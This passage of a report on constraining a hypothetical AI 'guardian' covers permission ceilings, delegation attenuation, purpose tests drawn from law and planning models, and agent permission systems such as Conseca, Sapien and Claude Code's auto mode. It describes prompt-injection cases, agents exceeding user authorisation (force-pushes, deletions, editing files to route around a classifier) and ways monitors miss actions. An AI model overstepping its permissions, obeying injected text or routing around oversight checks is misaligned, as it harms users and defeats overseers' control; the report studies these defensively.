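AI agents often create other agents to handle parts of a task. If a guardian with a limit of 20 orders creates ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of its permissions, together they could issue 200. Uchibeke says version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport has no formal rules for passing on permissions. Surapani and colleagues found that none of the three representative agent setups they examined had a verifiable way to narrow permissions at each handover.

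The repair is to let delegated permissions only shrink, which security researchers call attenuation. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, a sub-agent's token must keep the same action *a* and resource *r* as its parent's. If *b* is the number of uses, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed, the sub-agent's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

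The last condition ensures that the chain eventually ends. The condition on *b* compares each sub-agent only with its parent, so alone it would let ten sub-agents have 20 orders each. Their allowances must also come out of a common total. Sikaroudi's Concordat software does this by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so a guardian that gives away five of its 20 orders has 15 left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

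Withdrawing power can be as hard as limiting it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may keep working after its parent has changed plans, and a message's approval may lapse while it waits in a queue. The program should therefore check permissions again when the action takes effect. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system checks every link back to the original token each time, so cancelling a parent's token also stops its sub-agents.

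In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that tokens with fixed contents adapt poorly to changing circumstances, and propose attaching conditions that a program evaluates when the token is used. For example, a sub-agent might have power over a border only while an official register shows that a ceasefire is in force. The program can check the register, but not whether the ceasefire is real.

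Attenuation controls only the power that the guardian hands over. If the guardian persuades a friendly government to send its own army, it passes on no token, so attenuation doesn't limit the army. Drafters can partly cover this by treating requests for outside help as a type of action with its own limits, but the program would have to recognise indirect requests too.

### What no ceiling can express

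Even a perfect set of ceilings doesn't determine which of the permitted actions is right. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an assistant may send only one email. The assistant is supposed to send its user's calendar to someone who has asked for a meeting, but that person's message also tells it to include a secret reset code. The assistant obeys, which uses up its one email, and the program then enforces the limit as written by blocking the legitimate reply. A guardian with one order left could likewise use it on the wrong army.

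Adding a field for the guardian's reason doesn't solve the problem. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require an agent to declare an intent from an approved list, such as paying a bill, but they don't treat the declaration as evidence of good behaviour, because the AI model supplies it. A guardian could mark every order "to prevent an invasion". Tokens don't solve the problem either. *CAPMAS* (2026), which describes a system for passing permissions between agents, notes that tokens can prevent an agent from gaining extra powers but can't show which powers a request warrants.

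A program can't judge proportion either. It can confirm that an order to disable 200 tanks is within the limit, but deciding whether 50 would have been enough takes a judgment about the attack.

Ceilings also can't make the guardian do its job. A guardian that does nothing during an invasion stays within every cap on orders, force and spending. Drafters could add a deadline, such as a duty to report within an hour after two named governments declare that an invasion has begun. A program could check whether the report arrived on time, but not whether it was useful.

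## Writing the purpose test

People can disagree about whether an order keeps the peace, so a purpose test is easier to apply if it replaces that question with smaller ones about the order that evidence can help answer. Public law has a set of such questions for judging government actions, and company law has a rule against using a power for the wrong reason.

Suppose a country has moved three brigades up to its neighbour's border, and the guardian proposes to order them back 50 kilometres for 30 days. The order is within every ceiling, so a panel has to decide whether it also passes the purpose test.

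### Four questions from public law

When a government interferes with someone's rights, courts in the United Kingdom and several other countries ask whether the interference is proportionate. *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government's Sanctions Regime*, a summary of a 2025 case by the human rights organisation REDRESS, divides this into four questions. Is the goal legitimate? Is there a logical link between the action and the goal? Could a less harmful action achieve the same result? Does the public benefit outweigh the harm to the individual? Lawyers call these legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance.

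A guardian's aim is legitimate if the mandate lists it. Preventing an invasion qualifies, but improving the neighbour's position in trade talks does not. The guardian should name its aim before it acts, because afterwards it could find a respectable one for almost any order. But naming an aim proves little. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) points out that software for enforcing purposes usually treats them as meaningless labels. Its own method also checks that the stated purpose can be achieved. A similar check would stop the guardian from justifying an order as preventing an invasion that had already happened.

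To meet the suitability requirement, an action only has to advance the goal in some logical way, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). Moving the brigades back would pass if it gave the neighbour an extra day's notice of an attack, but would fail if the likely attack was by long-range missile, which the move wouldn't affect.

Necessity is harder to judge. A warning, a team of observers or a withdrawal of 20 kilometres might have been enough. Someone can nearly always think of a slightly milder order, such as a withdrawal of 49 kilometres, and UK Human Rights Blog notes that courts limit this search and let lawmakers decide exactly where to draw the line. A drafter could therefore ask whether the guardian had a clearly milder option that it should have expected to work about as well.

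The mandate should also require the guardian to list the options it rejected. According to REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules Sanctions Proportionality briefing paper* (2025), nobody in the 2025 case had presented a workable alternative to the sanctions. A country that has just received a withdrawal order may have only hours to suggest an alternative.

Balance can sometimes be calculated. If an invasion would kill 20,000 people and the order would cut the chance of one from 10% to 4%, the order would save 1,200 lives on average. If it also left border towns open to an insurgent group that might kill 50 people in those 30 days, the benefit would still be much larger than the harm. Most cases will be harder, because the harm may be a country's loss of control over its own army, and there is no agreed way to compare that with lives. It makes sense to ask about balance last, since the question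 is unnecessary for an order that has already failed an earlier one.

The panel should also ask the same questions about a series of orders, because twenty withdrawals that each looked necessary could together leave a country unable to defend itself.

### Using a power for the wrong reason

An order can pass all four questions even if the guardian issues it for some other reason. Company law deals with this problem by allowing directors to use a power only for the purpose for which they hold it. Osborne Clarke's *UK Supreme Court rules on the duty of directors to exercise powers* (2015) quotes the court's definition of this abuse as "doing acts which are within its scope but done for an improper purpose".

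The case concerned JKX, an oil and gas company whose board could restrict shares when people failed to comply with a formal request for information (UKSC Blog, *Eclairs Group Ltd & Anor v JKX Oil & Gas plc*, 2015). The power existed to make them comply or to punish them for not complying, but the board used it to influence a shareholder vote. The UK Supreme Court held that the directors had acted for an improper purpose.

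A guardian's motive can matter even when its order is justified. Suppose ten countries mass troops on their neighbours' borders in the same year and the threats are equally serious, but the guardian orders back only the four armies that belong to its operator's rivals. Each order might be proportionate, yet together they would amount to using the guardian as a weapon. A ban on ulterior aims gives the panel a reason to examine the six cases in which the guardian did nothing.

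The rule is hard to apply because it concerns a person's actual reasons. Osborne Clarke quotes the court as calling the test "necessarily subjective". A court can question directors and read their emails. A guardian may also keep records of its reasoning, but if it knows the panel will read them, it could write them to persuade the panel.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, define purpose in a way that an auditor can partly check from behaviour alone. They argue that an action is for a purpose if the actor chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They focus mainly on privacy rules, such as the American rule that hospital staff may use medical records only for treatment and a few other purposes. They expect the definition to work for other rules too, including those on travel expenses.

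They describe planning with a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices whose results are uncertain. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the actor might be in
- a set of actions, including doing nothing
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state
- a reward, which is a number for how well an action in a given state serves the purpose
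- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

A strategy picks one action for every state. If it picks action *a* in state *s*, its value there is

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*),

where *r* is the reward, *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s′*, and the sum covers all the possible next states. In words, the value is the reward now plus the discounted average of what follows. Someone planning only for this purpose would choose a strategy with the highest possible value in every state. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, which the actor could have left out without serving the purpose any less well.

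Their example is a hospital doctor who owns a private clinic that analyses X-rays. The doctor takes an X-ray of a patient. There is a 90% chance that it shows the problem clearly, so the doctor can make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to a specialist service such as the clinic, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12. If *γ* is 0.9, the doctor's choices have these values for the purpose of treatment:

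| X-ray | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 |
| Clear | Send it to the clinic, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send it to the clinic | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Do nothing | 0 |

If the hospital's log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it to the clinic anyway, the auditor can rule out treatment as the purpose, because nobody planning only for treatment would have sent it.

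If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best plan for treatment. But suppose the doctor earns a profit worth 9 from each referral. A doctor who cared only about profit would have sent it too, so the log doesn't show which purpose the doctor had.

Let *L* be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and *P* the set of behaviours that someone planning for the permitted purpose might show. If *L* and *P* share no behaviour, the auditor can rule the purpose out. If they overlap, the purpose is possible. Even if all of *L* lies inside *P*, some other purpose might have led to the same behaviour, and Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule.

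They don't find this very worrying, because such a person is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for a doctor with one patient, but less reassuring for a guardian, which might behave well only until it had a chance to do something worse.

By contrast, an auditor can sometimes prove that someone obeyed a rule against acting for a particular purpose. If nobody seeking profit would have taken the actions in the log, the auditor has proof that the doctor obeyed a "not for profit" rule. Drafters could therefore add prohibitions to a purpose test, such as "not to help the operator's companies", since the guardian could sometimes prove it had obeyed them.

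Looking at more cases also helps an auditor judge purpose. In Tschantz and colleagues' example, a doctor seeking profit would also earn 9 by referring patients whose X-rays were clear, so their numbers don't support their suggestion that this doctor could follow exactly the same strategy as one seeking treatment. An auditor who looked at a hundred patients could probably tell the two doctors apart, unless the profit-seeker held back to avoid suspicion.

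### Purposes that fail

The clinic's test fails one time in five, and then the doctor never reaches a diagnosis. The doctor still sent the X-ray for treatment, because sending it was the best plan at the time. Similarly, a withdrawal order can be for peace even if the war starts anyway.

Most people seem to judge the purpose of an action by what the person planned, rather than by how it turned out. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, a 2012 follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, analysed survey answers from 187 people. The survey described a hospital worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that allowed this only for treatment. When the worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker had planned only to save money and the treatment happened to succeed,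 71% thought the worker had broken it.

The survey told people what the worker was planning, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led respondents to connect purposes with plans. A panel won't know what the guardian was planning, but it will usually know how events turned out, and may be tempted to approve lucky orders and condemn sensible ones that failed. The purpose test should therefore tell the panel to judge an order by what the guardian knew, or should have known, when it issued the order.

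### Applying the planning model to a guardian

Suppose the guardian can warn the country with the three brigades, order the brigades back or destroy the country's tanks. If the model assigns a value of 100 to preventing an invasion and rewards nothing else, destroying the tanks scores highest because it is most likely to work. An auditor using this model would have to conclude that a guardian that only sent a warning wasn't planning for peace.

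The drafters can correct this by deducting points for intrusion:

| Option | Chance of preventing the invasion | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | 90% | 1 | 89 |
| Order the brigades back | 95% | 10 | 85 |
| Destroy the tanks | 99% | 40 | 59 |

The warning is now the best option. If the country had ignored two earlier warnings and a third had only a 60% chance of working, that warning would score 59 and the withdrawal order would be the best option. The founding powers would have to agree on the deductions, which account for necessity and balance.

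The result also depends on the probabilities. The withdrawal order is justified only if a warning has less than an 86% chance of working, and nobody can measure that chance the way a hospital can measure a test's success rate. The guardian could defend almost any order by giving a low estimate, so the panel should get its estimates from someone other than the guardian.

Tschantz and colleagues worry that their model is too strict for humans, who often fail to find the best plan and would look guilty after an honest mistake. A guardian could look guilty for the opposite reason, because it knows something that the auditor's model leaves out. If it knows about a secret missile base near the brigades, for example, a good order may look pointless to the auditor. Ruling out a purpose is therefore only as reliable as the auditor's model, so the guardian should be able to present evidence before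 the panel decides.

Actions with more than one purpose are also hard to judge. In another example from the 2011 paper, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. The conference has offered to pay his travel costs. Judging a flight's purpose by whether he would have taken it without the lecture seems to give the wrong answer. Without the lecture he would have driven to New York, so the conference would have to pay for that flight too. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem unsolved. It would come up often for a guardian with several duties, which might, for example, close a laboratory both to stop bioterrorism and to prevent a rival AI.

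Their practical advice is to remove ulterior motives where possible. Many hospitals would ban doctors from referring patients to clinics they own, even if this prevented some useful referrals. A mandate could likewise forbid the guardian from owning shares or selling services in countries where it can intervene. Such a rule would affect the proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which would allow the system to earn money in the world economy.

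The model can also help drafters turn a purpose into a simple rule. Tschantz and colleagues consider doctors who have access to every record in a regional database but may open them only for treatment. Reading a stranger's record helps only if that patient later seeks treatment, while studying medicine helps every patient. In simulations where a given patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being next, reading that patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could conclude that doctors should open only the records of patients they are likely to see. Drafters might similarly simulate the guardian's surveillance and let it read an officer's messages only if the officer commands forces near a disputed border.

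### Writing a policy for each operation

An audit comes too late to stop a bad order. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe a way to translate a purpose into limits before an AI agent starts work. Their system, called Conseca, writes a new policy for each task:

1. A user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model reads the request, the instructions for the agent's tools and any information that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of contacts. It doesn't read incoming emails, because an attacker could have written them.
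3. The model writes a policy that lists the permitted actions and gives a reason for each rule. The developer can ask the user to approve it.
4. An ordinary program checks each action against the policy and refuses anything the policy doesn't permit.
5. If the program refuses an action, it sends the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails only from Alice's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails, since the task doesn't require that.

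Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each one five times. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, none under one that banned all changes, and 12.0 with Conseca. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded these messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

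The test was small and used invented tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the model may misunderstand what the user wants, and that it can't predict the right actions when they depend on something it isn't allowed to read, such as an email from the user's manager. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it might allow a thousand emails that are harmless individually but together flood someone's inbox.

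Tsai and Bagdasarian helped develop a successor, *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose policies depend on what the agent has already done and learned. If a user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first look up last week's payments. It can then pay only someone who appears there, and only the amount that person sent. Sapien can also leave part of a policy blank and fill it in once the agent has read a document the user told it to follow.

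The team tested whether an attacker with full control of the agent could still do harm under the policy. On a set of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the AI model. On 108 longer tasks with 212 attacks, it blocked 64.6%, compared with 32.4% for a simpler Conseca-style policy that allowed or banned each tool for the whole task. Under both sets of policies, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did with no policy.

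In one attack on the longer tasks, the agent had to compile feedback on job candidates, and the attacker wanted it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation. Attacks like this are hard to stop because doing the job and sabotaging it both involve writing in the same file. Sapien can use another AI model to check whether a text is faithful to its source, but the test was designed on the assumption that the attacker could fool that model every time.

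A guardian could use a system like this at the start of each operation. For the three brigades, the policy might permit one warning and then, only if satellite images showed them still in place, an order to those brigades alone. Like the intent certificates, the policy would expire with the task. The panel could judge the purpose once, when it approved the policy, and let a program check each order.

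Sapien's mistakes suggest that such policies would sometimes block good orders. One policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the agent couldn't finish the task. A policy for the border crisis could fail in the same way if an army had renamed a brigade.

The approach also depends on a trustworthy statement of the purpose. The user of an email assistant provides one, but a guardian might start most operations itself. A policy based on the guardian's own description of the crisis would be only as reliable as that description, so someone else would have to state the task. The statement also has to be precise, because Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a wide policy, which may permit harmful actions.

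### Words that people interpret differently

The reader of Neyman's proposal who asked about Chinese police officers in Taiwan concluded that no set of simple, unambiguous rules could describe international politics without loopholes. Libertarians have long tried to limit the state to stopping people who "initiate violence", but they disagree about whether trespassing or squatting counts. The reader expected the same kind of disagreement between countries.

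The objection is strong against a mandate that relies on a single phrase but weaker against purpose tests in general, because people who disagree about squatting can still agree that sending 500 tanks into another country is violence. The drafters need to settle as many cases as they can in advance and decide what happens in the rest.

Listing examples is the simplest way to write the purpose test. Neyman does this in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, and also excludes ordinary crime and perhaps Taiwan.

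A clause that used both methods might read: "An invasion is the entry of one state's armed forces into territory that another state governs, without that state's consent. It includes landing troops on an island, but not a patrol that crosses a border by mistake and leaves within a day."

This wording would settle many cases, but the political dispute would start during drafting. The word "governs" protects Taiwan, so China might insist on a different one. The phrase "armed forces" leaves out police officers, so a government could put its soldiers in police uniforms. If the drafters added armed police to the examples, another government could send armed customs officers, so loopholes will remain.

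The drafters could also choose a narrower aim. Another reader of the proposal had independently thought of a guardian that would prevent only the creation of other powerful, self-improving AI systems. This reader thought also preventing biological weapons was probably necessary and possible, but that general peacekeeping would make the job much harder. A ban on making certain viruses is easier to define than a ban on aggression, but a guardian that enforced only the virus ban would have to allow ordinary wars.

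The mandate needs a default for cases that remain unclear, and the safest one for limiting the guardian is that it doesn't act. This default requires the guardian to show that an event falls under the mandate, and it prevents the guardian from using a vague word to gain power. Conseca has the same kind of default.

But people can also be harmed if the guardian does nothing. If a government began killing a minority and called it a police operation, a guardian that waited for certainty might wait until most of them were dead. A country planning an attack would also try to make the case as unclear as possible. The drafters could reduce this problem by setting different defaults for different powers. In an unclear case, the guardian might still watch closely, publish what it saw and send a warning, but it would need a clear case to give orders or use force. A country could still seize an island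 with men in police uniforms if it ignored the warning.

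## Joining the layers so that purpose can only narrow

Drafters who combine ceilings with a purpose test must also decide what happens when an order passes one and fails the other. Under the narrowing rule, failing either is final, so the program would block the twenty-first order of the month even if the panel agreed that the order would stop a war. Drafters will be tempted to add an exception for cases like this.

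### What an exception does to a ceiling

As before, *A* is the set of actions within every ceiling and *J* is the set that the judges approve. The narrowing rule keeps the permitted set, *A* ∩ *J*, inside *A*. Now let *X* be the set of actions outside *A* that a good enough purpose can unlock. The permitted set becomes

(*A* ∩ *J*) ∪ (*X* ∩ *J*) = (*A* ∪ *X*) ∩ *J*.

This is an ordinary two-layer mandate with its ceilings at *A* ∪ *X*. If the cap is 20 orders and the panel may approve up to five more in an emergency, the real cap is 25. If the panel may unlock anything, *A* ∪ *X* contains every action, so only the purpose test limits the guardian, and the cap of 20 is just a default that applies until somebody argues successfully for more.

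Under the narrowing rule, the people who judge an order cannot raise the cap to approve it, but the founders can still raise it by amending the mandate. The founders can also write exceptions that a program can check, such as a cap that rises to 25 when five named governments sign. They should then treat 25 as the ceiling when they estimate how much harm the guardian could do.

### Certificates that only shrink permissions

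*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, from June 2026, applies the narrowing rule to office software. A fixed policy sets out what an agent may ever do, and a short-lived certificate sets out what the user's current request justifies. The system works like this:

1. The server reads the user's own message. It doesn't draw permissions from attachments, web pages or earlier AI output, because an attacker could have influenced them.
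2. A set of rules or an AI model turns the message into a certificate. This lists the kinds of action requested, the records involved, limits such as a maximum amount, a confidence score and an expiry time.
3. The server takes the tools that the fixed policy allows, removes those that the certificate doesn't justify, and offers the agent the rest.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the server checks it against the fixed policy, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and compares the action's details with the certificate.
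5. If a check fails, the server refuses or asks the user to clarify. Otherwise it carries out the action or, if the action is risky or the confidence score is low, holds it for review.

If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent gets no export tool, even though the company lets it export records for other jobs. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate should block an entry of 2,350.

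Certificates can't widen permissions, because the server accepts an action only if the fixed policy also allows it. This holds even if an attacker corrupts the certificate, as long as every action goes through the server.

Nothing guarantees that the certificate matches the request. In a test, three AI models identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests, but the right records for only 18% to 58%.

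In a further test, the whole system ran with the same three models on invented tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the server carried out no improper action but accepted 40 improper drafts. In 24 of these, the agent tried to create an entry that exceeded the user's request, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. The other 16 came from misleading tool descriptions.

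The certificates may have done little to prevent improper actions. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, the underlying system carried out no improper actions even without certificates, because it saved risky changes as drafts. In the 108 trials with proper requests, the agents never completed the task outright. They produced an acceptable draft in 36 trials and wrote a malformed request in 67. A stricter check, applied afterwards to the recorded results, would have removed all 40 improper drafts but also cut the acceptable ones from 36 to 15.

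A guardian's draft might be a disabling order waiting for an official's signature. The narrowing rule would keep the order within the permission limits, but a hurried official might still sign a bad one.

### The order of decisions in auto mode

Auto mode, the Claude Code feature whose AI check Willison distrusts, combines fixed rules with a purpose test in a product that people use every day. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's documentation and an engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describe this order:

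1. The fixed permission rules described earlier apply first, and can block an action, send it to the user or let it through.
2. Actions that only read files go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project.
3. An AI model called the classifier judges everything else. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action, and the model reasons more carefully about those the filter flags.
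4. If the classifier refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments, or hostile text in a file, to get an action approved.

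Auto mode also suspends very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Claude Code restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules is incomplete. Narrow rules can have loopholes too, so users can choose to send every shell command to the classifier.

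A guardian's mandate needs a similar safeguard. An action within the fixed limits should still have to pass the purpose test, unless the drafters have decided that limits alone are enough for the power being used.

Claude Code has three kinds of prohibition, which differ in whether the user's purpose can override them:

| Prohibition | What applies it | What can override it in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
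| Permission denial set by an organisation | A program that matches patterns | Nothing |
| Hard denial | The classifier, reading a rule in ordinary language | Nothing, if the classifier applies the rule correctly |
| Soft denial | The classifier, reading a rule in ordinary language | A listed exception or a specific request from the user |

In this report, only the permission denial counts as a ceiling. A soft denial is a default that a specific request can override. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. That is sensible when the user is responsible for the project.

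Anthropic later added hard denials for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A good reason can't override a hard denial, but the denial still depends on an AI model recognising a leak.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much unnecessary power auto mode leaves an agent. The researchers proposed actions that the agent's task didn't require and weighted each by the harm it could do. Auto mode allowed about 30% of them by weight, compared with 8% to 13% for four research systems in their standard settings. When the researchers put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. A guardian with a purpose test like this would do almost anything within its ceilings for whoever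 wrote its instructions.

### How often the purpose test fails

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how auto mode performed on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
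| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made auto mode much less annoying, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but treated something resembling consent in the conversation as covering the whole action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

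A guardian's panel could easily mistake a request for a general aim for permission to take a specific action. Suppose two governments ask the guardian to "stabilise the border", and it proposes to disable 200 tanks. The request is genuine and the proposal is related to it, but neither government agreed to lose its tanks. The purpose test should therefore require the panel to identify what authorises the specific target and amount of force, as well as what authorises the general aim.

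*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking Claude to cancel "my stale job" on a computer cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidental oversteps in ordinary work, because the paper's tests placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

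The system failed partly because file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions in the test, never reached the classifier. When the usual command was missing, Claude often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored data, which had the same effect. All 51 unsafe edits went through. The classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did judge and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. A guardian could have a similar gap in review if a panel judged its orders to armies but not its changes to the databases those armies relied on.

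The classifier has since improved. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the classifier had blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks that exposed weaknesses in it, and Anthropic then reduced its miss rate on Apollo's tests from 12% to 7%. These attacks were synthetic, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for real oversteps.

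### How a ceiling limits the harm from mistakes

Suppose a faulty guardian proposes 100 improper orders in a year, each to disable 100 tanks in the same country. Nobody knows how often a panel would wrongly approve such orders, but at an illustrative rate of 17%, it would approve 17 of them and the country would lose 1,700 tanks.

Now add the earlier ceiling of 500 tanks in any 365 days. The program stops the guardian after five orders, so the country loses 500 tanks. Even if the panel approved everything, the loss would still be 500 instead of 10,000. If *N* is the number of improper orders, *q* the panel's miss rate, *h* the harm from each order and *B* the budget, then

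expected harm ≤ min(*Nqh*, *B*).

The panel's 83 potential refusals don't help much here, because a guardian that keeps trying can still use up the budget. The mandate could fix this by suspending the guardian after a few refusals, as auto mode does when it hands over to a person. If three refusals in total triggered a suspension, an average of about 0.6 improper orders (3 × 0.17 / 0.83), or about 61 tanks, would get through first. A well-behaved guardian would rarely trigger the suspension. At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, it would issue an average of 750 proper orders before its third wrongful refusal.

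### When both layers fail for the same reason

The ceiling of 500 works only if the program counts the tanks correctly. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the guardian report 20 disabled tanks for every 100 it actually disables. If the program relies on these reports, it will allow 25 orders before its count reaches 500. If the panel relies on them, it may consider every order proportionate and approve all 100. Without a suspension rule, the losses would be:

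| Who relies on the faulty reports | Tanks lost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 500 |
| The panel only | 500 |
| The program only | 1,700 |
| Both | 2,500 |

The program and the panel should therefore get their facts from different outside sources.

Ceilings such as lists of permitted targets also work as filters, and their misses can overlap with the panel's. Suppose the ceilings miss a share *p* of improper orders and the panel would miss a share *q*. The share that passes both is

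*pq* + *φ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *φ* is the correlation between their misses. If *p* is 10%, *q* is 17% and the misses are independent, *φ* is 0 and 17 of every 1,000 improper orders get through. If the panel misses every order that the ceilings miss, the figure is 100. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they fail together 10% of the time.

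Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% and an AI judge missed 10.5%. The two together let 1.3% through, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together let 5.2% through, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. That corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.43. With that correlation, the ceilings and panel in the example would let through about 65 of every 1,000 improper orders.

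Using a judge from a different company made little difference in Yang's tests. Human programmers have a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task.

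These results favour combining a program with a judge over combining two similar judges. But Yang didn't establish that the rules and judges were independent, and nobody in the test adapted their actions to get past both. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't designed for. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' overall misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Drafters should assess a new ceiling by the improper orders it stops after the panel has approved them, because its accuracy alone is a poor measure of what it adds.

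Every extra layer can also block good actions. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested AI reviewers on 1,215 access requests. Their best reviewer wrongly approved one. Adding a second reviewer, with approval from both required, removed that mistake but blocked 171 lawful requests. In another test, a reviewer failed to give a usable answer in up to 124 of 160 cases. The system blocked those actions, so anyone who counted only the harmful actions stopped would mistake the failures for good judgment. A guardian's records should therefore list refusals separately from failures to answer.

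### Where a guardian differs

In both working systems, a user's request sets the purpose. If Claude Code misunderstands, the user can explain, approve the action or leave auto mode. A guardian acts among governments that want different things, so one government's clear request can't count as consent from another. The guardian also shouldn't have a mode in which its permission limits stop applying.

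The stakes are lower for coding agents too. Anthropic lets file edits skip the classifier partly because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. A country can't restore its army that way after a wrongful order. Anthropic says that even for software, auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Software also makes it easier to check an action before approving it. *Shall We Approve? (2026)* describes a user who asked Claude Code to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The paper's system exposed the problem by running the command in a sandbox and reporting its effects to the approver. A guardian could simulate an order to an army, but the result would depend on guesses about how the army and its neighbours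 would react.

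## Setting the margin between ceilings and expected needs

A cap of 20 orders a month and a budget of 500 tanks a year are only examples, and drafters need a way to choose the real figures. If they set a ceiling at exactly the power they expect the guardian to need, the guardian will have too little in the first crisis that is worse than expected. If they set it far higher, it will rarely hinder the guardian but will do little to protect people from a faulty one. To choose the margin between the ceiling and the expected need, drafters can borrow from inventory theory, economic models of delegation and experiments on today's AI agents.

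### A rule from inventory theory

A newsagent has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one, and risks either losing sales or being left with unsold papers. Inventory theory has a simple solution, which also works for setting a monthly cap on orders.

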